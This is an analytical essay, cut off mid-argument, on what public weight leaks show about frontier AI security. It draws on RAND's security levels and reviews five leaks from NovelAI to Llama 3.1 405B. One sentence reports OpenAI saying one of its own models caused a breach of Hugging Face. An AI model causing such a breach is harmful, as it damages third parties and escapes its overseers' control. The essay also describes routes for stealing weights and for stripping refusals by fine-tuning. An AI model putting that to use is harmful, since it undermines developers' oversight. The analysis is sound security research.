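# What the Public Record of Weight Leaks Can and Cannot Show About Frontier Model Security

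## Model weights, leaks, thefts and security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, uses them in a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns a user's text into a reply. When training ends, the developer has a set of files containing the weights. For a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, these files can total terabytes.

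Copies of several companies' models have reached the public without permission. The public record, meaning what outsiders can find in news, court papers, company statements and official reports, contains no case of a state stealing a leading closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights to itself). Words such as "leak", "theft" and "secure" cover quite different situations, so they need definitions before anyone can judge what these two facts mean for the protection of frontier models.

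### Why a copy is enough

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Its lead author, Sella Nevo, concentrated on weights because they combine all the expensive inputs, which are computing power, training data and the research staff's improvements to the training process. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of text averaging about three quarters of a word). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output, so someone who obtains the weights avoids nearly all the expense.

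A thief with the weights still needs processors to run the model and needs to know its architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, though not always completely. Nevo called these hurdles "fairly small potatoes" in the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

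Anyone who holds a model's weights can also change them. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and they monitor traffic to their servers for signs of abuse. Someone with a copy of the weights can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples, and can avoid the monitoring by running the model outside the developer's servers. The developer also cannot recall the copy or fix a flaw in it.

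*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, contrasts weights with stolen research ideas. An idea for better training is useful only to a group with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every model the group trains afterwards. A weight file can be used at once, without further research. It becomes less competitive as newer models come out, though how much that matters depends on what it is used for. Nevo worried most about abuse, and a model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after its maker has released a better one.

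A thief can copy model weights without changing the original files, so nothing goes missing for the owner to notice and the model keeps serving customers. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, made this point about advanced attackers in particular, who can enter, copy the files and leave without altering them. Evidence of the theft has to come from records of who read the files or from an unexplained surge in outgoing data. Terabytes of weights are harder to move unnoticed than a list of passwords, but the thief may not target the main copy. RAND points to backups, researchers' temporary duplicates and checkpoints (snapshots from partway through training) as copies that a security team may not be watching, or may not know exist.

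### Closed models, gated releases and open weights

Users of a closed model send text to the developer's servers and get text back, often through an application programming interface (API), without having access to the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. RAND excludes open-weight models from its study because guarding a copy of the weights is pointless when they are public.

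Gated release lies between the two. The developer gives copies of the weights only to approved outsiders, such as academic researchers or business customers. Meta released its LLaMA model this way in 2023, giving it to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely", as Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris, and a copy then leaked. Each recipient is a possible source of a leak, however good the developer's own defences are, because recipients store the files on machines the developer does not run and can pass them on.

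The line between closed and gated models is slightly blurred. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, the public API, and "on-premises" deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model. A company that sells on-premises deployment of an otherwise closed model has in effect made a small gated release.

### Leaks, thefts, misuse and distillation

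A weight leak occurs when weights become available to the public without the owner's permission. A weight theft occurs when someone copies weights without permission, whether or not anyone publishes them. The two overlap only in part. A hacker who breaks in, copies the files and posts them online has committed a theft and caused a leak. An approved researcher who publicly uploads a gated model has caused a leak but not committed a theft, because the developer willingly provided the weights. An intelligence service that copies a closed model for its own use, without being detected or publishing it, has committed a covert theft.

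A leak is public by definition, so a patient outsider can hope to list most of the important ones, but a theft enters the public record only if someone discovers it and someone then discloses it.

Unauthorised use through the interface differs from a leak or theft because the weights stay on the developer's servers. A person may log in with stolen credentials or prompt a model into answering requests it is meant to refuse, but the developer can still close the account or change the model. Nevo mentioned such use as abuse that can happen "even if nothing is stolen", and RAND excludes the misuse of legitimate APIs from its scope.

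Distillation means sending a model a large number of questions and training another, weaker model on its answers. The new model imitates the stronger one's behaviour but has its own weights. RAND still includes distillation among its 38 ways of attacking model weights, because it studied mimicry of weights as well as copying. Distillation does not count as theft in the narrower sense that matters for the public record. A company can lose much of its lead to distillation without anyone accessing its weight files, so news of distillation is poor evidence about how well the company guards them.

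In model extraction, an attacker tries to work out a model's weights by asking it many questions, since each answer carries a little information about them. Researchers have used ordinary API access to recover one component, the embedding matrices (tables that link tokens to the model's internal numbers), from several OpenAI models. A complete extraction would be a weight theft even though nobody had broken in. RAND's experts disagreed about whether that is realistic, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

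### RAND's five security levels

A model can only be called "secure" against a particular kind of attacker. RAND therefore rates protection by the strongest category of attacker it is likely to stop, on a scale from security level 1 (SL1) to security level 5 (SL5), and describes each category by people, time and money. The table follows the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them. The budgets are upper limits for a single operation.

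| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has fewer resources but starts with access |
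| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge |

RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it estimates to be the minimum. Each list includes the measures from the levels below it. The SL1 and SL2 lists consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as updating software promptly, using multi-factor login, and keeping weights on servers and never on laptops. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND regards them as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

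Nevo calculated for Rodriguez and Harris how large the insider risk can be. If 50 employees can read the weights, and the head of the company is 98% confident in each of them, the probability that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%, assuming they act independently. The chance of a leak is therefore about 64%. To reduce this risk, a company at SL3 gives fewer people access and requires them to use the weights through software that makes copying difficult. It also needs two independent layers of defence, because an attacker at this level may get through the first.

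SL4 adds states to the attackers considered at SL3, and these attackers hold a stock of zero-days, software flaws still unknown to the maker. Nevo worried that three layers of defence work well against someone with one or two zero-days but much less well against someone with 50 or 100. At SL4, RAND asks for four independent layers and, at critical points, no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware. The weights stay in isolated storage, and dedicated hardware limits how fast data can leave.

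For example, such a cap could lengthen the transfer of a terabyte (8 trillion bits) from a little over two hours at one gigabit per second to about three months at one megabit per second. The experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to that work.

SL4 also involves confidential computing, in which the hardware protects the weights even while the model is running. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology promising but not ready for production. The other measures are organisational. The company needs security staff with experience of intelligence agencies, tests employees' integrity from time to time, and vets its investors. It also accepts that this level of security makes research slower and less convenient.

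At SL5 the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold again. Except for the copies that serve users, weights stay on a network with no outside connections, behind eight independent layers of defence. Nobody gets unsupervised access. Software and hardware come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable supplier, and when a critical system fails, staff leave it down rather than connect an outside device to repair it. In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. In a later policy proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against top-priority state operations. He suggested small pilot facilities that would run models without training them from scratch, followed by government-owned data centres costing tens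 of billions of dollars.

RAND's upper security levels are much less certain than its scale suggests. RAND defines each level by the attackers it stops, but a company can only install security measures, and experts have to judge which measures would stop which attackers. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, where evidence is plentiful because defenders see tens of thousands of such attacks every year. They disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nevo thinks known breaches of well-defended organisations refute the first view. He finds the second slightly too pessimistic, because states have failed to get some of the secrets they wanted.

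The feasibility scores behind the security levels apply to a single operation, but the most capable states can mount more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind in a year. A defence that would probably stop any one of them could still fail against repeated attempts.

### Two inferences from the record

The known leaks are evidence that labs cannot protect their closed frontier models only if the leaked models had similar protection. A model that its developer gave to nearly anyone who asked did not. Whether a lab can protect its models also depends on the attacker. A lab could be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service and still stop every amateur, and a leak through a careless recipient would be little evidence of how well it could resist either.

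The opposite inference is that the labs are secure because no state is known to have stolen model weights. It also leaves out the attacker, but its main weakness is that such a theft could stay secret. A state that copied a closed model's weights would leave the original files in place and have good reason to keep quiet. The inference is therefore only as strong as the chance that a state theft, if it had happened, would be publicly known by now (the surfacing probability).

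## Listing the known weight leaks and deciding which count

Reporters and users call many things AI "leaks", including source code, draft announcements and logins that gave access to unauthorized people. Because this list is meant to help assess the protection of weights, it includes an incident only if it meets three conditions: the public could get weights complete enough to run the model, the owner had not agreed to that, and either the owner or a technical comparison has confirmed that the files were genuine.

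Five incidents meet the criteria: one from 2022, two from 2023 and two from 2024. Several others come close, and a reasonable person could include some of them.

### What each rule removes

Counting only leaks of weights excludes nearly every incident that made headlines in 2026. In the spring Anthropic accidentally released about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant, according to The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026). A misconfigured content management system at the same company exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, some of them about an unreleased model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) uses "leaked" to mean unauthorised access to a model. The OECD's incident-database entry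 *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) uses "theft" to mean distillation through networks of accounts. In July OpenAI said that one of its own models had caused a breach of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The weights requirement also excludes the older case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software.

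None of these incidents is known to have given an outsider a runnable model, so the list excludes them. The same rule excludes the embedding matrices that researchers recovered through OpenAI's API, since one component of a model cannot run alone. Without this rule, the list would be more than twice as long, and most of the additions would not concern weight files.

The permission rule excludes models that an owner published and then regretted publishing. Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and soon withdrew it, saying they had missed a required toxicity test. Users kept their copies and passed them on. Microsoft had lost control of the weights, but its own team had put them up for download. Leaks of gated models still count, because the owner gave users permission to hold a copy but not to publish it.

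Confirmation is the hardest condition to apply, because "technical comparison" covers methods of very different strength. The strongest method compares hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a leaked file with the same hash as an official copy is identical to it. The hashes won't match if someone has converted or compressed the leaked copy, but a tester can then put the official copy through the same conversion or compare the two sets of weights directly. Comparing the models' answers gives much weaker evidence. Two models may answer alike because they share an ancestor or because one was distilled from the other.

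All the strong methods for confirming a leak compare the leaked files with an official copy. If the developer has never released one, outsiders have to rely on the developer's word. The rule is therefore easier to satisfy for gated models, and for open-weight models that leaked early, than for closed ones, which biases the list towards models that many people had anyway.

The third rule excludes Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the London company Stability AI. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August 2022, describes it as "reportedly" leaked on the message board 4chan before its release. Stability had already given copies to researchers, and it published the weights on 22 August. The report is probably right, but it is neither confirmation from the owner nor a comparison of files. A looser third rule would make this the earliest case on the list.

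### The break-in at NovelAI

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and generating anime-style pictures. Its owner, the American company Anlatan, launched the picture generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later, intruders got into Anlatan's GitHub repositories, and 4chan users were soon sharing a large package of the company's files over BitTorrent. Anlatan did not explain at the time how the intruders had got in.

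The company announced the breach on Twitter but mentioned only software and source code. The incident would fail the first rule if judged by that announcement alone, and some summaries still describe it as a source-code leak.

Evidence that weights had leaked came the following month. A Japanese-language page on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces a complaint that Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November 2022, objecting to the distribution of "leaked checkpoint" files. Users of image models call any saved file of weights a checkpoint, whether or not training had finished. Later that month Anlatan (2022) sent GitHub a notice saying that a user had been distributing "our model and development code". The signatory swore to the notice's accuracy under penalty of perjury. Anlatan had no obvious reason to invent the loss of its main product, though companies sometimes overstate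 their case in such notices.

About two years after the break-in, NovelAI published the weights of its oldest anime model, *nai-anime-v1-full*, for research and personal use. The upload omits the parts that anyone can take from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the public model NovelAI had built on. People who kept the leaked package can compare it with this official release. NovelAI had no known plan in 2022 to release the model, so the leak did more than bring forward a planned release.

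### Copies already in outside hands

In the next three cases the developer had itself given weights to outsiders before the leak.

Meta began taking applications for LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could get a copy if they accepted a noncommercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. About a week later, a 4chan user called "llamanon" posted a BitTorrent link. Someone then proposed adding the link to LLaMA's GitHub page, beside Meta's application form, to save bandwidth.

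Accounts of the LLaMA leak differ slightly on its date and contents. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* puts the post at about 9:45 p.m. IST on a Thursday, which makes it 2 March. The Verge Today, a site that reproduces The Verge's report, gives 3 March. Tech Newsday lists only the smallest and largest models in the torrent, while *Runaway LLaMA* describes a single link to the entire package. A second proposal on GitHub pointed to a torrent with a different set of weights, so the full family of models may have leaked in stages.

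The leak is well confirmed. Matthew Di Ferrante compared the download with an official copy and told The Verge that the two matched. Meta confirmed it less directly, by asking websites to remove copies and acknowledging that some people had tried to get around its approval process. Nobody has publicly established who llamanon was, or whether that person was an approved recipient or got the files from one.

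The Meta incident belongs on the list because Meta's terms did not let recipients publish the model, however readily Meta had handed it out. Two members of the U.S. Senate (2023) questioned the word "leak", putting it in quotation marks in a June 2023 letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) summarises their argument that Meta's vetting appeared to have been minimal and that the full model was online within days. Their complaint bears on how much protection the weights ever had.

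Stability AI announced SDXL 0.9, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, on 22 June 2023. It was a preview of version 1.0, which the company aimed to release openly in mid-July. In the meantime, researchers could apply for the weights under a research licence. By early July, copies were circulating among people without that licence. Version 1.0 came out on 26 July, roughly three weeks later.

The evidence about SDXL 0.9 is more informal than the evidence about LLaMA. Stability's staff discussed the leak with users online and treated the files as real, and every approved researcher had an official copy to check them against. It is unclear who first leaked the files. The leaked model was also not the one due for open release. Stability kept training it and, a few weeks after the leak, released version 1.0 for free, with different weights and better performance.

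The third case is miqu-1-70b, a language model that an anonymous Hugging Face user called "miqudev" posted on 28 January 2024 without explaining where it came from. Somebody had quantised the files, rounding each weight so that it took up less space. Seventy billion weights fill 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but roughly 45 gigabytes at about five bits, which is small enough for a well-equipped hobbyist to run. A quantised copy loses some precision but behaves much like the original, so it satisfies the first rule.

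Users suspected that the model came from Mistral, a French developer, because its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the company sold only through an API. This resemblance was weak evidence, because a model distilled from Mistral Medium might have given similar answers. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, settled the question on 31 January, when he wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. He said Mistral had trained it from Meta's Llama 2 and distributed it "quite openly" to selected customers.

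Mensch added that the leaked copy carried a watermark. A developer can mark each customer's copy slightly differently to trace leaks, but he did not say whether Mistral had found the customer that way. Without his statement, miqu would have remained as uncertain as the Stable Diffusion report, since nobody outside Mistral and its customers had an original to compare it with. Mistral had announced no plan to publish the model, so miqu, like NovelAI and LLaMA, was a leak of weights that were not about to become public.

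### Models that appeared before their release date

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest open-weight model from a leading American developer, on 23 July 2024. The day before, someone had uploaded a copy to Hugging Face under the name "miqu-2", a joking reference to the Mistral leak, and a torrent link followed on 4chan. The download was about 820 gigabytes, close to the 810 gigabytes expected for 405 billion weights at two bytes each.

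Meta had prepared the launch with more than 25 partner companies, including the large cloud providers, several of which offered the model to customers from the first day. Benchmark scores for the model also appeared in a public Microsoft repository on 22 July. Quite a few people outside Meta evidently had access before the release, but nobody has publicly shown which organisation the leaked copy came from, or ruled out Meta itself.

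This case has the weakest confirmation of the five. The first reports came from users, and the file size proves little because anyone can fill 820 gigabytes with random numbers. It still belongs on the list because the official weights became available within about a day. Anyone with enough disk space could then compare the earlier copy with them, so a fake would soon have been exposed. A stricter reader could require a published hash comparison and drop this case, leaving four.

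OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b looks similar at first but fails the first rule. On 1 August 2025 a post on X reported that the model, OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years, had shown up on Hugging Face. The forum user skadamat, in *OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face*, shared the post on Hacker News, where commenters argued over whether OpenAI had revealed it by accident or on purpose. The official release followed on 5 August. In OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* a sample prompt tells the model that details about it have leaked, and asks it to work out how many "experts" it has per layer. (Experts are sub-networks, of which only a few process each token.)

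Users had saved a configuration file that listed 36 layers with 128 experts each. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the same figures, which confirms that the description was genuine. The match is not evidence that anyone obtained the weights, and no copy of them is known to have circulated before 5 August.

Users spotted Alibaba's Qwen3 models on ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site, shortly before the company announced them in late April 2025, and the pages then disappeared. Some people may well have downloaded weights, but the files were on Alibaba's own account and the company was about to publish them. The permission rule excludes uploads like these that went live a few hours early, because counting them all would fill the list with publishing mistakes. Someone studying carelessness at AI companies would have good reason to count them.

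It is even less clear which incidents belong on the list when they involve small image models. Copies of Illustrious, an anime model, circulated while its developer was charging for early access, and the developer told complaining users that it planned an open release. Many such incidents may never reach the news. The list is probably close to complete for well-known language models, whose leaks attract thousands of downloaders within hours, but much less complete for specialised models with a small following. Of the incidents reported from the start of 2025 to 6 December 2026, none involving a well-known language model passes all three rules.

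| Date | Model | Who held copies | Route | Confirmation | Time from leak to planned release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2022 | NovelAI's image models | Anlatan | Break-in to the company's repositories, then a torrent | Anlatan's notices to Google and GitHub | No release planned; the company published one model about two years later |
| 2 or 3 March 2023 | Meta's LLaMA | Meta and approved researchers | Torrent posted on 4chan by an unknown user | Comparison with an official copy; indirect statement by Meta | No public release planned |
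| Early July 2023 | Stability AI's SDXL 0.9 | Stability AI and approved researchers | Copies of the research release; source unclear | Informal remarks by staff; researchers had official copies | About three weeks, to version 1.0 |
| 28 January 2024 | Mistral's "miqu" | Mistral and early-access customers | Upload to Hugging Face by a customer's employee | Mistral's chief executive | No release planned |
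| 22 July 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Meta and probably some launch partners | Upload to Hugging Face, then a torrent; source unknown | Official weights available for comparison a day later | One day |

### Whether anyone has confirmed a weight theft

A list of leaks does not show how many thefts there have been. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI risks with guidance from more than 100 experts, states that as of December 2025 there had been no "confirmed, publicly documented" theft of model weights (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). People arguing that AI companies are secure are likely to quote that sentence, so its exact meaning matters.

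Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because the NovelAI intrusion was a weight theft. Outsiders broke into private repositories and took files. The owner confirmed that the files included a model, and its notice to GitHub has been public since November 2022.

The NovelAI incident was both a theft and a leak, because intruders broke in and the weights ended up on public file-sharing networks. Bengio and colleagues name theft and leakage as distinct dangers, so one could defend the sentence by counting the incident only as leakage. But the company's defences fail in the same way whether or not the intruders post the files.

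Limiting the claim to certain models works better and fits the scope of the report. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the most capable general-purpose systems, which they define as able to perform a wide variety of tasks. NovelAI's generator was a closed model but not a frontier model, because it drew anime pictures and Anlatan had built it on a model that anyone could download.

Miqu slightly complicates even the narrower claim. It was a general-purpose language model, and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak. If the customer's employee had no right to take a copy, the leak was also an insider theft from a recipient of the weights, but Mensch did not say in his short statement what the employee was allowed to do. He called the model old, and Mistral was selling better ones by then, so miqu was at most close to the frontier.

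A claim consistent with both cases would be that nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights from its developer. This is considerably narrower than "no model weights have been stolen" because it doesn't cover smaller companies or copies held by customers.

Bengio and colleagues published the original sentence in February 2026, and it described the position two months earlier. It therefore does not cover the year that followed, and any later edition or update that repeats it would need a new cut-off date and a fresh check. The narrower version was still true on 6 December 2026. The year's incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI involved code, documents, access and model behaviour, and neither company had reported losing a frontier model's weights.

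## Working out what protection each leak tested

A leak tests only the protection around the copy that got out. To find out what that protection was, an outsider can ask four questions about each of the five leaks: How far was the model from the best closed model of its day? Before the leak, was it due for release or already held by outsiders? How much skill did the leaker need? Which barrier failed?

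The first two answers indicate how much reason the developer had to guard the files. The other two indicate how strong an attacker the protection faced and whether a closed lab would rely on the same protection.

### How close the leaked models were to the frontier

MMLU, a common test of language models at the time, has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so guessing scores about 25%. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports 63.4% for LLaMA-65B, the largest LLaMA model, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports 86.4% for GPT-4, both with five solved examples in the prompt. LLaMA-65B therefore made about 2.7 times as many mistakes. The gap was wider on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, where LLaMA-65B solved 23.7% and GPT-4 solved 67.0%.

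For a question about security, GPT-4 is a fairer comparison for LLaMA than GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model that the public could use in early March 2023. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March, less than two weeks after the LLaMA leak, but already had it on its servers when LLaMA leaked. A thief looking for the best closed model would have wanted GPT-4, and LLaMA was well behind it. LLaMA was much closer to GPT-3.5, which scored 70.0% on MMLU. Touvron and colleagues reached 68.9% with a briefly fine-tuned version of LLaMA-65B.

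RAND more generously counts one leak, and arguably two, of "one of the most capable models of its time", citing news reports about LLaMA and miqu. That count is defensible if the phrase covers a dozen or so models, but labs presumably guard their very best models most closely.

GPT-4 was still the leading model when miqu appeared in January 2024. It led the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmark results into one scale, for roughly a year after its release. According to The Decoder, users found miqu as good as or better than Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, in most tests, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 beat it. These were informal tests from the first few days, so they give only a rough idea of how capable miqu was. The model was also already a few months old. Mistral had finished miqu's main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, in September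 2023, according to a statement by Arthur Mensch that VentureBeat, a technology news site, reproduced.

Llama 3.1 405B is the exception. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it scored 87.3% on MMLU, against 89.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 89.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading closed models that summer. On HumanEval the three scored 89.0%, 90.2% and 92.0%. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page ranks the model second among the 67 that Epoch AI tracked at the time, with an index score of 128 to Claude's 130. Meta called it the first frontier-level open-source model, and the programmer Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, agreed that it was competitive with both rivals. So a model close to the frontier did leak, but Meta published it about a day later.

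The two image models have no comparable score. Either may have been the best available for some style of picture, but neither had the general abilities that make people worry about frontier model theft.

### Release plans and the skill needed

NovelAI's model was the only one that was not due for release and, as far as anyone knows, had not been given to outsiders. Stability AI and Mistral had given outsiders copies of their models, and Meta had probably done the same with Llama 3.1 405B.

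Whether Meta meant to keep LLaMA's weights restricted is less clear than people often suggest. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta "planned on open sourcing it anyway", but Meta had announced no such plan, and Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives preventing misuse as the reason for limiting access. Touvron and colleagues wrote that they were releasing the models "to the research community", but wrote in their conclusion that the models were "released openly". Nevo probably overstated the plan, but his main point, that Meta was not treating LLaMA as critical to secure, still holds because Meta was giving the files to applicants.

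Someone who already holds an official copy needs very little skill to leak it, only the ability to make a torrent or open a Hugging Face account. The leaker of miqu may have received the files already quantised, or may have quantised them with free software.

The skill of the NovelAI intruders is unknown. If the launch of the picture generator three days earlier attracted them, they worked within the few days that RAND allows an amateur. They could also have been inside for weeks, or have bought a stolen password from someone more capable.

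| Leak | Distance from the best closed model | Due out, or with outsiders? | Skill needed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Specialised image model; no common score | Neither, as far as is known | Unknown | Access controls on a small company's repositories |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Far behind: 63.4% on MMLU, against 86.4% for GPT-4 | With approved researchers | Very little, given a copy | Licence terms on a gated release |
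| SDXL 0.9, 2023 | Unfinished image model; no common score | Both | Very little, given a copy | Licence terms on a gated release |
| Miqu, 2024 | Behind GPT-4, by an uncertain amount | With selected customers | Very little, given a copy | A customer's control over its own staff |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Close: 87.3% on MMLU, against 89.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Due in a day; probably with partners | Very little, given a copy | Secrecy before a launch |

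### Where the failed barriers sit on RAND's scale

The first measure on RAND's list for SL1, its lowest security level, is "Sensitive data remain internal." Meta, Stability AI and Mistral had each chosen to share the models that later leaked with people outside the company. A developer can in principle share a model and still protect its weights, for instance with hardware that runs them without revealing them, but none of the three is known to have tried this. Meta relied mostly on each approved researcher's promise to respect a licence to keep LLaMA from becoming public.

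An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked Miqu. RAND first asks for protection against insiders at SL3, but this leak apparently did not test that level of protection, since nothing suggests that the customer had the copy-resistant software SL3 requires. The leak therefore shows that this copy had less than SL3 protection against insiders, but not that an insider can defeat SL3 measures.

NovelAI's leak is the only one of the five in which intruders are known to have got past a company's own defences. It tested ordinary commercial security, in this case the access controls on code repositories at Anlatan, the small firm behind NovelAI. RAND asks for access control at SL1 and for monitoring of every copy of the weights at SL2. Without knowing how the intruders got in, nobody can tell whether Anlatan lacked either measure or had both and was beaten by a more capable attacker.

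Which protection the Llama 3.1 405B leak tested depends on who uploaded the model. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* describes the leak on Hugging Face as accidental, but puts the word in quotation marks and does not name the person responsible. The leak would be a failure at SL1 if somebody forgot to make a repository private, but the same kind of leak as miqu if a launch partner's employee uploaded the model deliberately.

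So three of the leaks, and probably four, tested gated distribution. None is known to have tested the storage a leading lab uses for a model it intends to keep closed.

### Whether leaks of gated models tell us about closed ones

These leaks are still useful because they confirm that a lab cannot regain control of a model, including a closed one, once its weights are published. *Runaway LLaMA* describes how users put copies of LLaMA on several sites within days of the 4chan post. Meta's requests to remove them did not get the model back.

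These leaks also show that model weights can get out through a company's insiders and partners. The person who leaked miqu worked for a customer, so the developer's own vetting and monitoring didn't cover them.

Miqu also shows the limits of watermarks. Mistral could have used the one in the leaked copy to identify the customer it came from, but the employee still uploaded the files. A watermark can deter only a leaker who knows about it and expects consequences. In this case the public consequence was mild. Mensch commented under the upload that the poster "might consider attribution".

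That comment also supports the opposing argument. Companies reasonably guard less closely what they mean to release or have already shared widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, perfect secrecy would have kept the weights private for one more day. A lab whose income depends on keeping a model closed has far more to lose, so one would expect it to spend far more on protection. Nevo took this view of LLaMA and told Rodriguez and Harris that "from a security standpoint, this was not a major event".

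The chance of a leak also depends on the number of recipients. In an invented example, a developer gives a model to 1,000 outsiders, each with an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%. A leak is almost certain even though nearly every recipient is trustworthy, so we could infer little from it about how careful any one of them was. If the developer instead gives the model to five organisations, each with the same 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 2.5%.

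One reply is that closed weights are also held outside the developer's own systems. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models from its cloud, and Amazon and Google serve Anthropic's from theirs. Mistral designs its models so that businesses can run them on their own machines, according to Contrary Research, which studies private companies for investors. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes attacks through vendors. If several partners hold a closed model, its security depends partly on the weakest of them, and miqu is an example of a leak through a weak partner.

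This reply correctly shows that a closed model's weights can be held by companies other than the developer. It does not show that a large cloud company treats Claude's weights the way Mistral's customer treated miqu. A cloud host can run a model for thousands of customers without letting any of them read the files, whereas the customer's employee evidently could read and copy them. The comparison depends on how many people at each host can copy the full weights, which outsiders generally do not know. If the number were 50, the 0.5% in the example above would look very optimistic given Nevo's arithmetic about trusted employees.

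On balance, the leaks support the claim that if a developer gives readable copies of its weights to many people outside its control, it should expect a leak. How far this applies to a particular closed model depends on how the developer's partners hold the weights, which the leaks do not show.

### Leakers who want an audience

Leakers' motives also skew the list. Nevo said that attackers at the lower levels usually want money or act "for the lols", because it is funny or impressive. Those who act for the lols need other people to see the result. Four of the five leaks, all but SDXL 0.9, passed through 4chan. According to Tech Newsday, the person who posted LLaMA chose a thread where users tried out chatbots for role-play. Tech Newsday interpreted the later GitHub link as a dig at Meta's application process.

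Hobbyists want a model they can run. Touvron and colleagues pointed out that the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA worked on a single graphics processor, and Willison soon had it running on a laptop. People with the right software could use the leaked language models almost at once because the models followed designs that Meta had published.

A leaked closed frontier model would be less useful to the public. *GPT-4 Technical Report* withholds the architecture and even the number of weights, so the public would have had no ready-made program for loading stolen GPT-4 files. The files would also have been enormous. The company would have much more reason to pursue the matter. Rodriguez suggested in the interview that the people behind the LLaMA and miqu leaks had not expected serious repercussions.

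Llama 3.1 405B fits this explanation less well. At full size it needs at least eleven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which few hobbyists own. It leaked anyway, probably because so many people were waiting for it. A leaker may be satisfied with an audience that can download and discuss the files but not run them, and some leakers would surely post a closed frontier model for the fame.

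Still, motive affects which thefts become public. A criminal who posts stolen weights can no longer sell them, and a state that wants to use them secretly has no reason to publish them. The lack of any publicly posted weights from a closed frontier model is therefore evidence mainly about people who would have wanted to publish them.

### From "LLaMA leaked" to "a closed frontier model could be stolen"

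The argument from the first statement to the second needs at least six premises, though people often treat it as a single step.

1. Someone made LLaMA's weights public without Meta's permission. The leak supplies this.
2. Someone outside Meta was able to copy the files. The leak supplies this too, but it was never in doubt, since Meta provided them for approved researchers to download.
3. A closed lab protects its best weights no better than Meta protected LLaMA. The leak does not supply this, and the objection about release plans gives a reason to doubt it.
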